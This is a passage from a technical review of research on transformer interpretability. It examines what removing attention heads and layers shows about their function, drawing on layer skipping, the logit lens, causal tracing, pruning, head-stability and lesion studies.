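Based on these and several other results, Lad and colleagues propose that models process text in four stages. Many words and names consist of several tokens, and in the first stage, detokenization, the early layers would combine these into one unit. As evidence, they show that heads in early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens, and that attention becomes less local with depth. One head in an early layer of Pythia-2.8B moves information from the earlier tokens of a long word, such as "refurbishments", to its last token. The damage from deleting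 the first layer is also consistent with detokenization, but it is weaker evidence because much of the damage may be spoofing.

In the second stage, feature engineering, the model would work out properties of the text that are useful later, such as which meaning of a word applies. Lad and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the residual stream whether a word like "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. The probes were most accurate in the middle of the network, but accuracy was low throughout, at roughly 50 to 65% on a yes/no question. The results therefore show where this information is easiest to read, but not that the model has determined the word's meaning there.

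The evidence for the third stage, prediction ensembling, comes partly from the logit lens. This method takes the residual stream after some layer and applies the model's final step to it, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. The result is a provisional set of probabilities p for the next token, and its entropy measures how uncertain they are:

entropy = −sum over tokens of p × log₂(p).

Entropy is 0 bits if one token has all the probability, and about 15.6 bits if GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are equally likely. In the models tested, entropy stayed high through the early layers, then fell steadily from around the middle. The provisional predictions also moved closer to the final ones from about that point.

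The logit lens applies a step that training fitted to the last layer's output, so a prediction stored in a different form halfway through the model would look like noise. The model may therefore form a prediction before the lens can decode it, and high entropy doesn't prove that no prediction exists yet.

Individual neurons in the feed-forward sublayers give a second line of evidence. Lad and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the matrix that produces the logits, which gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's logit. A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a few tokens and has little effect on most others, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers the logits of a few. Prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint in all 16 models and became more common after it. But they make up no more than about 3% of the neurons in any GPT-2 layer, so naming a stage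 after them leaves most of its neurons unexplained.

Near the end of the network, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons. This is the proposed fourth stage, residual sharpening, in which the model would remove features it no longer needs and lower the probability of unlikely tokens. To test this, the researchers ran each layer in a block of five twice in a row. Repeating a block in the second half of the network lowered the entropy of the final prediction. Lower entropy means the model is more confident, whether or not it is correct, but they also report better benchmark scores when the repeated block was 80 to 90% of the way through.

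The stages are averages over many tokens. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages may share a layer, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. The preprint called the stages a framework, but the published version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), calls them a "hypothesis".

One of their less prominent results bears on whether layers are redundant. In Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL, they compared a feed-forward sublayer's output in its usual place with its output after a swap. In the first half of the network, a sublayer moved one place earlier produced output close to that of the sublayer it displaced. Sublayers in the second half still produced their own output, which was nearly orthogonal to that of their neighbours. If that holds more widely, a late layer can be removed because it adds a small separate term, not because the next layer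 adds the same thing.

### What do later layers build on?

On the refinement view, late layers only refine the current prediction, so removing one should have little effect on the layers after it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers.

They first compared the length of each sublayer's output with the length of the stream it is added to. The ratio dropped sharply near the middle and stayed low until the last few layers. Growth of the stream alone would make the ratio decline smoothly, so the sudden drop suggests that the layers themselves start to behave differently at about that point.

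Short outputs can still matter, so the researchers also skipped layers. Write c(l) = x(l+1) − x(l) for what layer l adds to the stream. The experiment then works as follows:

1. Run the model on a text and record c(l) for every layer and token.
2. Run it again on the same text, but skip layer s by passing on x(s) unchanged. Call the new outputs c′(l).
3. For each later layer l, compute the relative change |c(l) − c′(l)| / |c(l)| at every token, and keep the largest value.

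If layer 60 normally adds a vector of length 10, and skipping layer 50 changes that vector by 2, the effect of layer 50 on layer 60 is 0.2. To isolate the effect on later tokens, the researchers skipped the layer only up to some point in the text and took the largest effect among the tokens after that point. They measured the effect on the model's predictions in the same way, using the largest change in the output probabilities.

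Skipping a layer in the first half of the model substantially changed what later layers computed at later tokens. Skipping one in the second half had a much weaker effect, and skipping a late layer for the earlier part of the text barely changed the predictions for later tokens. However, skipping a late layer did change the prediction at the current token, often considerably. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers do important work that is mostly independent from layer to layer and concerns only the next token.

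This is a better test than deletion followed by a benchmark, because it shows where a layer's effect goes. It also means that the late layers aren't idle. But the main results rest on only ten GSM8K problems. Taking the largest effect over all tokens helps catch brief but strong effects, though it can't reveal a dependence that none of the ten problems requires. As with other deletions, some of the measured effects may be due to spoofing.

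The same pattern appeared in the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and less strongly in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The October 2025 version of the paper adds the OLMo 2 family. In Qwen3-32B, by contrast, the early layers seemed to gather information without building on one another's results from earlier tokens. Layers began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64, and one layer did much of the combining. Late layers still had little effect on later predictions, but cutting a block just past the midpoint of this model, as the Llama results would suggest, could remove the layers that the rest of the computation depends on.

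### Do harder problems use more layers?

A problem with several steps might need more layers, since each step has to wait for the result of the one before. If so, late layers should matter more for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues summarised where the influence lies with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by the effect e(l) of skipping each layer:

depth score = [sum over layers of l × e(l)] / [sum over layers of e(l)].

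In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 20/10 = 2. With effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4, it rises to 3.

They computed the score for questions that require a chain of facts, and for mathematics problems graded by difficulty, with 20 examples at each level. The score didn't rise with the number of facts or the difficulty. They also erased the residual stream of a single token at successive layers to find the depth at which the model stopped using it. In Llama 3.1 70B, the numbers used in later steps of a sum stopped mattering at about the same depth as those used in earlier steps. The Qwen models used more of their layers, but that number was also roughly fixed.

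The researchers infer that these models don't solve a subproblem and then build on the result in deeper layers. Another explanation for the mathematics results is that a worked solution spreads the steps over many tokens, so a harder problem may need more text but no more layers per token. This explanation applies less to the factual chains, where the model answers directly. In both cases, 20 examples per level would show a large shift in depth but not a small one.

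Other evidence suggests that models do adjust their use of depth, at least a little. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short stories about families, with questions that require combining a known number of relationships. For example, if Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Cara's father, finding that Ann is Cara's grandmother takes two steps. The researchers used the logit lens to see when a plausible answer appeared, and swapped parts of the stream between runs to see when information moved from one token to another.

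The paper reports limited evidence that pretrained models use more layers for harder tasks. Some of the larger models reached plausible answers in fewer layers when the task was easy. More generally, models used more layers to combine information across tokens as the chain of relationships grew. The evidence was clearer after fine-tuning on the task, especially when the fine-tuning didn't try to preserve the model's general language ability.

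These findings could be consistent with the constant depth score. If a longer chain made the model combine information up to layer 35 of 80 instead of layer 30, the logit lens or the swaps might detect it, while an average over all 80 layers would barely change. The disagreement could also come from the differences in tasks and models.

Fine-tuning had less effect in the experiments of Csordás and colleagues, who trained all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic. The model seemed to use more depth afterwards, but inspection of single examples showed this mostly at the last one or two tokens before the answer. Small models that learned arithmetic from scratch did use more layers for sums with more steps. The effect was stronger in a design that reuses the same weights at every depth, and in models trained to predict the answer but not the question. The researchers judged this from four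 examples, so it is only an indication.

Transformers therefore don't seem to be limited to one way of using their depth. Kapl and colleagues likewise found that models that gain layers during training use the later ones more.

### Does a deeper model compute anything new?

If the extra layers of a large model did new kinds of work, it should be hard to predict their contents from a shallower model. Csordás and colleagues compared two Qwen2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, the other with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map F to predict the larger model's stream from the smaller one's, and measured the relative error:

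error = |x_large(l) − F(x_small(m))| / |x_large(l)|.

Layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, layer 14 of the smaller model would correspond to about layer 24 of the larger one, since both are halfway through. The researchers conclude that the larger model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers, in smaller steps.

The pattern is good evidence that the two models do things in a similar order, but weaker evidence that they do the same things, because the best match can still be a poor one. A linear map might capture the topic and grammar of a text, which take up much of the stream, and miss a short vector that holds the answer to a sum. Training the maps took 80 days of GPU time, and the comparison covers only one pair of models. These differ in width as well as depth, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

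Extra layers do help. Csordás and colleagues analysed 132 models from a public leaderboard and found that deeper ones scored higher even after allowing for differences in width. Smaller steps could produce such gains if many similar layers average out one another's errors. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* favours this explanation and calls this use of depth "inefficient yet robust".

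### Can refinement explain the loss of arithmetic?

Song and colleagues and Shrestha and colleagues both found that removing a single layer can ruin a model's arithmetic. Some of the damaging layers are consistent with the refinement view, because they lie in the first half or near the middle, where its supporters expect the model to build up its answer. But Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, also lost much of its GSM8K score without layer 23 or layer 35, and this looks like a problem for the refinement view.

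Refining the next-token prediction can decide the answer when that token is a digit. Suppose the earlier layers give the right digit a probability of 40% and a wrong one 35%, and the late layers change these to 95% and 2%. Removing one of the late layers might be enough to put the wrong digit ahead. In ordinary prose the second choice is often a good alternative, but a sum has only one right answer. Csordás and colleagues consider it wasteful for a model to spend half its layers adjusting probabilities when most tasks depend only on the top few tokens, but in arithmetic the order of those few tokens matters.

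The skipping experiment also kept the text fixed. If skipping a late layer made the model favour a wrong digit, the model still received the correct digit from the original solution when predicting the next token, so the error didn't carry forward. When the model writes its own solution, the wrong digit becomes input for every later step. A late layer can therefore have almost no effect on later tokens in the skipping experiment and still be essential for solving the problem.

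So the two sets of results are compatible, but their compatibility doesn't show that the refinement view is right. A late layer that carried out the last step of a calculation would also affect the current token and hardly any later ones. The skipping experiment can't distinguish such a layer from one that only strengthens an answer already in the residual stream.

A more direct test would use sums with a one-digit answer and no written working. An experimenter could train a probe to read the answer from the stream at the last token, using some pairs of numbers for training and others for testing. If the probe can read the right digit straight after a late layer but not before it, that layer may be computing the answer. The probe alone wouldn't prove this, since the answer could have been there earlier in a form the probe can't read.

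The next step would be to give the late layer a wrong draft answer. For the sum 3 + 4, the experimenter would edit the stream entering the layer so that it favors 8 over 7, without changing the information about 3 and 4. The layer should then add support for 8 if it refines the existing draft, or for 7 if it calculates from the original numbers. Because the edit might produce a stream unlike any in training, the experimenter would also need to insert the right digit by the same method and check that the layer still behaves normally.

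## Can a function be read off a head or a layer?

Researchers who remove a head or a layer usually want to know what it does, and they often rely on one of four inferences:

- The model works without the part, so the part has no role.
- An ability fails without the part, so the ability is located there.
- The part survives pruning, so it was important in the original model.
- The head has a readable attention pattern, so it has the function that the pattern suggests.

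All four are reasonable first guesses, and all four can be wrong.

### Does a removable part have no role?

The inference that tests don't depend on the removed parts is safest when many parts are removed at once and the tests are varied. Llama-2-70B kept its average score on eight tests without 32 of its attention sublayers, so we can reasonably conclude that those tests didn't depend on them. Removing a single part supports a much weaker conclusion.

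Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, examined 64 heads in a transformer that summarises news articles, 32 in the encoder and 32 that give the decoder access to the article. They silenced each head in turn and scored 1,000 summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. The score changed significantly only when they removed a head specially trained to copy words from the article. If the other 63 heads had no role because each could be removed, the model should summarise just as well with only the copying head.

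Baan and colleagues then pruned the model with the learned gates that Voita and colleagues had used for translation. Removing 34 of the 64 heads lowered its ROUGE-1 score only from 38.76 to 38.67. When they silenced the remaining heads one at a time, six of the removals now lowered the score significantly. Some heads that had looked dispensable in the full model were necessary in the smaller one. They may have shared functions with heads that the pruning removed, or they may have acquired new functions while the gates were training. In either case, the first round of single removals did not reliably show what the heads could do.

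### Is an ability located where a removal destroys it?

A part can be necessary for an ability without carrying it out, so if an ability fails after a removal, this shows only that the removed part made a difference to it. Removing the first layer ruins almost everything a model can do, but this doesn't show that arithmetic, translation and grammar are all located there. Nguyen and colleagues found first-layer heads whose removal brought mathematics scores close to zero, and these heads may be a similar case. The researchers tested those removals only on mathematics problems, where a general breakdown would look the same as the loss of a mathematical ability.

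Testing a second task helps show whether a head has a specific role or whether removing it damages the model more generally. Suppose removing head A lowers a model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, but not on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Head A could have a role specific to the skills GSM8K tests, or GSM8K may just be easier to disrupt, since one wrong step can spoil an answer. In the second case, almost any damage to the model might lower the GSM8K score and leave the MMLU score unchanged.

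One task may be more fragile than another, a problem neuropsychologists also face when they study brain injuries. They look for a double dissociation, in which damage to area A harms task 1 but not task 2, and damage to area B does the reverse. If removing head A lowers a model's GSM8K score but not its MMLU score, and removing head B lowers the MMLU score but not the GSM8K score, a general difference in fragility can't explain both results. The two removals must do different kinds of damage, not just different amounts.

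Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that the model has two separate mechanisms. Suppose component A adds 3 points to the right answer's lead on task 1 and 1 point on task 2, while component B adds 1 point on task 1 and 3 points on task 2. The rest of the model puts a wrong answer 2 points ahead on both tasks. Removing A then makes the model fail only task 1, and removing B makes it fail only task 2, even though both components contribute to both tasks.

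| | Lead on task 1 | Lead on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2 (right) | 2 (right) |
| Without A | −1 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| Without B | 1 (right) | −1 (wrong) |

Both heads contribute to both tasks, although accuracy alone shows a perfect double dissociation. The overlap is visible in the lead, because removing B also reduces it by a point on task 1.

Plaut and Shallice showed in 1993 that graded damage to a small neural network can produce crossed deficits without separate modules. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They damaged five language models of about 1 billion parameters by zeroing some or all of the weights in one matrix at a time. Another AI model then checked 112,426 replies for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language that can follow brain damage.

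Damage to feed-forward sublayers shifted the replies towards unclear meaning, stock phrases and straying off topic, while damage to attention disproportionately harmed fluency and the form of words. These effects differed only in degree. The largest shift, in unclear meaning, was 2.2 percentage points, and the share of replies with at least one symptom was 59.4% for feed-forward damage and 56.8% for attention damage. Roll and colleagues describe the results as a stress test of the model's behaviour, not as the normal function of the damaged component.

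In Yin and Steinhardt's results, function-vector heads matter mainly for few-shot accuracy and induction heads mainly for the token-loss difference, which is close to a double dissociation. But the token-loss difference misses much of the harm from removing function-vector heads, so one of the two halves of the apparent dissociation may come from the measure.

Searching for such pairs can also produce false positives, because a model has so many pairs of heads that some will look dissociated by chance on any test set. A crossed result is convincing only if it also appears on inputs that weren't used to choose the heads.

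### Locating a fact and editing it

If a removal or a similar intervention shows where a model stores a fact, that should also be the best place to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They studied feed-forward sublayers, not heads, and located each fact with a method called causal tracing:

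1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record what each sublayer writes at each token.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle". In this example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the original outputs of a few neighbouring sublayers at one token, and see how much of the probability returns.

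The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

effect = [P(restored) − P(noisy)] / [P(intact) − P(noisy)].

If restoring some sublayers raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.4, the effect would be 0.399/0.922, or 43%.

The researchers then edited one sublayer's weights to make the model give a false answer, and measured how much the edit raised that answer's probability. If tracing had found the best place to edit, edits should have worked better where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the editing method's usual target, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

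The size of that gap is partly due to the editing method. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the finding also held when Hase and colleagues tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. The result was similar when they located facts by zeroing parts of the model's internal representations, which is closer to ablation.

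They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. An edit to a different layer can then override what the original layers contribute. This idea surprised them because earlier work indicated that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it. In Lad and colleagues' later experiments, however, swapping two neighbouring middle layers left most of the tested models' top predictions unchanged, which makes the idea less surprising.

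Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing is wrong. It had helped to show that feed-forward sublayers at the last token of the subject matter for recalling facts, and edits do work better there on average. In their view, tracing shows where a model carries information, while editing shows where a change can alter the answer. Steering a model's behavior by changing a component is therefore weak evidence that the component normally produces that behavior.

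### Are the heads that survive pruning the important ones?

A good pruning method should keep the parts that matter most, and some results suggest that it does. Voita and colleagues found that heads with recognisable roles were pruned last. In the summarisation model, all the positional heads remained after pruning and made up almost half of the heads left. If pruning keeps the same kind of head in two projects on different tasks, that kind probably does something useful.

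The survival of one particular head is much weaker evidence. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base five times on each of nine language tasks. The runs began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting values of a small layer added for the task. After each run, the researchers removed the heads and feed-forward sublayers with the lowest gradient scores as long as the model kept at least 90% of its full performance.

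They measured agreement between the runs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The kappa values for heads ranged from 0.15 to 0.32. If every run kept half of the heads, two runs would agree on about 50% of them by chance, and a kappa of 0.2 would mean that they agreed on about 60%. At each step most heads had similarly low scores, so tiny differences between runs could determine which heads were removed first.

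After retraining, randomly chosen sets of heads and sublayers also did nearly as well on most tasks as the sets that survived pruning. Prasanna and colleagues built "bad" models from the parts that pruning had discarded, adding some randomly chosen survivors to reach the same size. After retraining, these averaged 0.67 across the tasks, about the same as an older recurrent network (0.68) and well above always giving the most common answer (0.42). A similar model with random starting weights averaged 0.52. The discarded parts therefore contained something useful, which is further evidence that removable parts aren't necessarily useless. But the models were scored after retraining, so the results don't show what the parts did before it.

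How many heads survive pruning also depends on what else is removed. About 22% of the heads survived when Prasanna and colleagues pruned only heads, and 49% when they also pruned feed-forward sublayers. They infer that a model with fewer feed-forward sublayers has to rely more on its heads.

Some parts survived in all five runs for a task. On most tasks, models made only of these parts had 10 to 26% of the full model's weights and scored only about 10 points lower on average. Surviving all five runs is therefore better evidence that a part is important than surviving one, though only for that task and that set of pretrained weights.

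### Does a readable attention pattern show what a head does?

An attention pattern limits what a head can do. A head that attends only to the previous token can't get information directly from the start of the sentence. The pattern shows where the head gets its input, but not what it extracts or whether later layers use the result. By the middle of the network, the vector at the word "Paris" may also hold information from the whole sentence, so a head that attends to "Paris" may not be extracting anything about the city. Baan and colleagues point out that most research of this kind, including their own, assumes that each vector still represents the word at its position.

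Removing a head that seemed to attend to places made no significant difference to a model's news summaries, although attention to places sounds useful for that task. The head was also among those that pruning removed. The highest-scoring heads on a follow-up measure, including this one, gave about 30% of their attention to names, which made up only about 10% of the words. A second model, identical except for its random starting weights, had no such head and scored almost the same on ROUGE-1, 38.81 compared with 38.76.

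That still doesn't prove that the head did nothing. The human summaries averaged 56 tokens, so one wrong place name would affect about 2% of a summary and barely change its ROUGE-1 score. The two models also differed by about eight ROUGE points on a typical article, though their average scores were nearly equal. Baan and colleagues suggest that each model had its own strengths, perhaps including how well it reported locations. Checking the place names in the summaries would have tested the head's apparent role more directly.

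Making attention easier to read didn't make it a reliable guide to which heads the model needed. The researchers replaced softmax in most heads with sparsemax, a function that can set attention weights to exactly zero. The heads then focused more sharply on particular kinds of words, and removing any one of nine heads had a significant effect. But the model could lose 43 of its 64 heads, more than before the change. Pruning removed most of the heads that had specialised in grammar or names, and one of the few encoder heads it kept attended almost entirely to the word "the".

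Prasanna and colleagues looked for the same connection in BERT. They sorted attention patterns into simple types, such as attention to the next word or to punctuation, and a mixed type that might reflect more complex knowledge of language. The correlation between having a mixed pattern and surviving in all five runs was 0.015, or 0.025 when they also accounted for the length of the vectors each head was mixing. This is good evidence that the broad type of pattern doesn't predict survival, but their categories were crude, and they note that the model's knowledge of language may lie in combinations of heads.

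### Would another training run produce the same heads?

The missing location head raises the question of whether roles found in one model exist in another copy trained from scratch. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 kinds of small transformer, with 2 to 12 layers and at most 124 million parameters. They trained 50 copies of most kinds and five copies of the largest, changing only the random seed. To measure the stability of a head h, they:

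1. recorded its attention patterns on 100 prompts
2. compared them with the patterns of every head in the same layer of another copy, using cosine similarity averaged over the prompts
3. kept the similarity of the best match
4. repeated this for every other copy and averaged the results.

In symbols,

stability(h) = average over other copies of [maximum over heads j in the same layer of similarity(h, j)].

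A stability score of 1 means every other copy has a head with the same attention pattern. Heads in the middle layers scored lowest. In one eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The dip was deeper in models with more layers. Switching the optimiser from Adam to AdamW, which shrinks weights differently, made heads considerably more stable in the deeper models and left the models' ability to predict text almost unchanged.

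Part of the dip may come from how the measure works. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble one another more than heads in the middle. If all eight heads in a layer have nearly the same pattern, each is easy to match with a head in another copy.

Prompt length also affects stability scores. The first token can attend only to itself, so all heads have the same attention pattern there. If one head always attends to the current token and another always attends to the first, their similarity on a prompt of n tokens is 1/n, which is 0.2 for five tokens and 0.02 for 50. This effect alone should lower stability scores somewhat on longer prompts, and the researchers did find a sharp drop as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

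They also zeroed each head and measured the rise in perplexity. According to the paper's abstract, unstable heads in deeper layers become more important than their neighbours, which would mean that the heads whose removal does the most damage are also the least likely to reappear in the next model. The evidence for this is weak. The correlations within each layer are described in the results section as "small and somewhat noisy", and with only eight heads in a layer, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

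The residual stream appeared much more stable than the heads. Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure for it, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the result fits the idea that different sets of heads can produce similar contents in the stream. These results don't show how stable heads are in models with billions of parameters, which would be very expensive to train 50 times.

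### Is a head or a layer the right unit?

One head can have several functions. Kadem and Zheng cite a head in a four-layer transformer whose function changed with the context. Suppose a head copies names in stories and closes brackets in computer code. Someone who tests it only on stories will call it a name head, which is correct but incomplete.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence. It describes a search for groups of heads whose removal makes a model's writing resemble a particular type of aphasia. In Broca's aphasia, speech is broken and ungrammatical, while in Wernicke's aphasia it is fluent but makes little sense. The search used a classifier trained on transcripts of patients and healthy speakers. The search ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone, added heads to the group to be removed until the classifier gave the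 target type a probability above 0.5, and then restored any heads whose removal wasn't needed to stay above that level.

The search reached its target in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and type of impairment, and human experts agreed with 90% of the classifier's labels. The groups found for different types of impairment shared many heads. Each shared head may do two jobs, or it may do one job that both grammar and meaning depend on, such as keeping track of the subject of a sentence. The search also scored each group on a single piece of text, so some heads may belong to a group only because they affected that one story or set of instructions.

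One job can also involve many heads. Examples are continuing repeated patterns in Pythia-2.8B and retrieval in the models that Wu and colleagues studied. In such cases a claim about one head is too narrow, even if it is true.

A layer is an even less natural unit than a head, because it combines dozens of heads with a feed-forward sublayer. When Men and colleagues deleted the last layer of Llama-2-7B, for example, almost all the damage came from losing its feed-forward sublayer.

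A function might also correspond to a direction in the residual stream, to which many heads can contribute. To test this, the aphasia researchers subtracted the model's average internal state on healthy speakers' transcripts from its average on patients' transcripts, then added the difference to the stream as the model wrote. This also produced aphasia-like text, and *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reports that the effect carried over to other tasks more reliably than the effect of removing heads. But as with editing facts, changing the output through a direction doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction.

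### Roles that several methods confirm

Despite these problems, some heads have well-supported roles. The evidence is strongest when a head's attention pattern, its output and the effect of removing it all indicate the same role, because each kind of evidence can mislead for a different reason. For example, a readable pattern may have no effect on the model's output, and removing a head may do damage through spoofing.

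Induction heads are a good example of heads with an identifiable function. Researchers can identify them by how they attend to repeated random tokens, which doesn't depend on any benchmark. Crosbie and Shutova then confirmed their role in pattern matching by removing the heads and, separately, by blocking only their characteristic attention. The name movers in GPT-2 small are another example, because their attention, their output and how backup heads respond to their removal all fit the same role.

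*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes a similar approach to words with more than one meaning. The researchers chose heads whose attention to the clarifying words had grown as the model got better at distinguishing meanings. Zeroing these heads made the model worse at telling meanings apart. As a control, they also zeroed heads in the same layer whose attention to the clarifying words hadn't grown, which helps separate a specific loss from general damage to the layer.

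Kadem and Zheng describe a 2025 study by Basile and colleagues that classified heads by their outputs rather than by where they attend. It matched the outputs of heads in Mistral-7B and other models to groups of related words, such as countries or colours. Removing the "country" heads lowered scores on geography questions but not on other categories. In a model that describes images, reversing the output of the colour heads removed colours from the descriptions, and multiplying it by five filled them with colour words. Given what Hase and colleagues found about editing, the selective loss on geography is stronger evidence of what the heads normally do than the control over colour words. Kadem and Zheng's review misreports some older papers, so its account of these results deserves some caution.

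### What a sound claim has to report

These cases suggest what a claim about the role of a head or a layer needs to include:

- **The model and the inputs.** A role found on short English prompts in one model may not extend to code, long texts or another model. If the claim is about a type of model, it needs evidence from several training runs.
- **The replacement.** The report should say whether zeros, an average or another input's output took the place of the removed part, and preferably show that the result holds for more than one of these.
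- **Any retraining.** The report should give scores from before retraining as well as after it.
- **A measure that can detect small effects.** This means giving the lead or the prediction loss as well as accuracy, and using written answers if the claim is about writing or reasoning.
- **Matched controls.** Removing the same number of other heads from the same layers shows how much damage to expect from any removal of that size.
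- **Abilities that survived.** Without at least one unaffected task of similar difficulty, the removal may have caused a general breakdown.
- **Joint removals and the response of other parts.** These reveal redundancy and self-repair, which can hide a role completely.
- **How the researchers chose the part.** If they picked it because of its effect on a test, they need to measure the effect again on new data.
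- **Evidence about the mechanism.** Blocking a particular attention pattern, or restoring a particular output, tests the proposed job more directly than removing the whole head.

Crosbie and Shutova's claim about induction heads in Llama-3-8B meets many of these conditions, including matched controls and a separate test of the attention pattern. However, they tested only one trained copy of the model, and some of the heads they removed may also act as function-vector heads. Their results support the claim that this model needs those heads for those tasks, but don't show whether the heads matter only because they continue repeated patterns.
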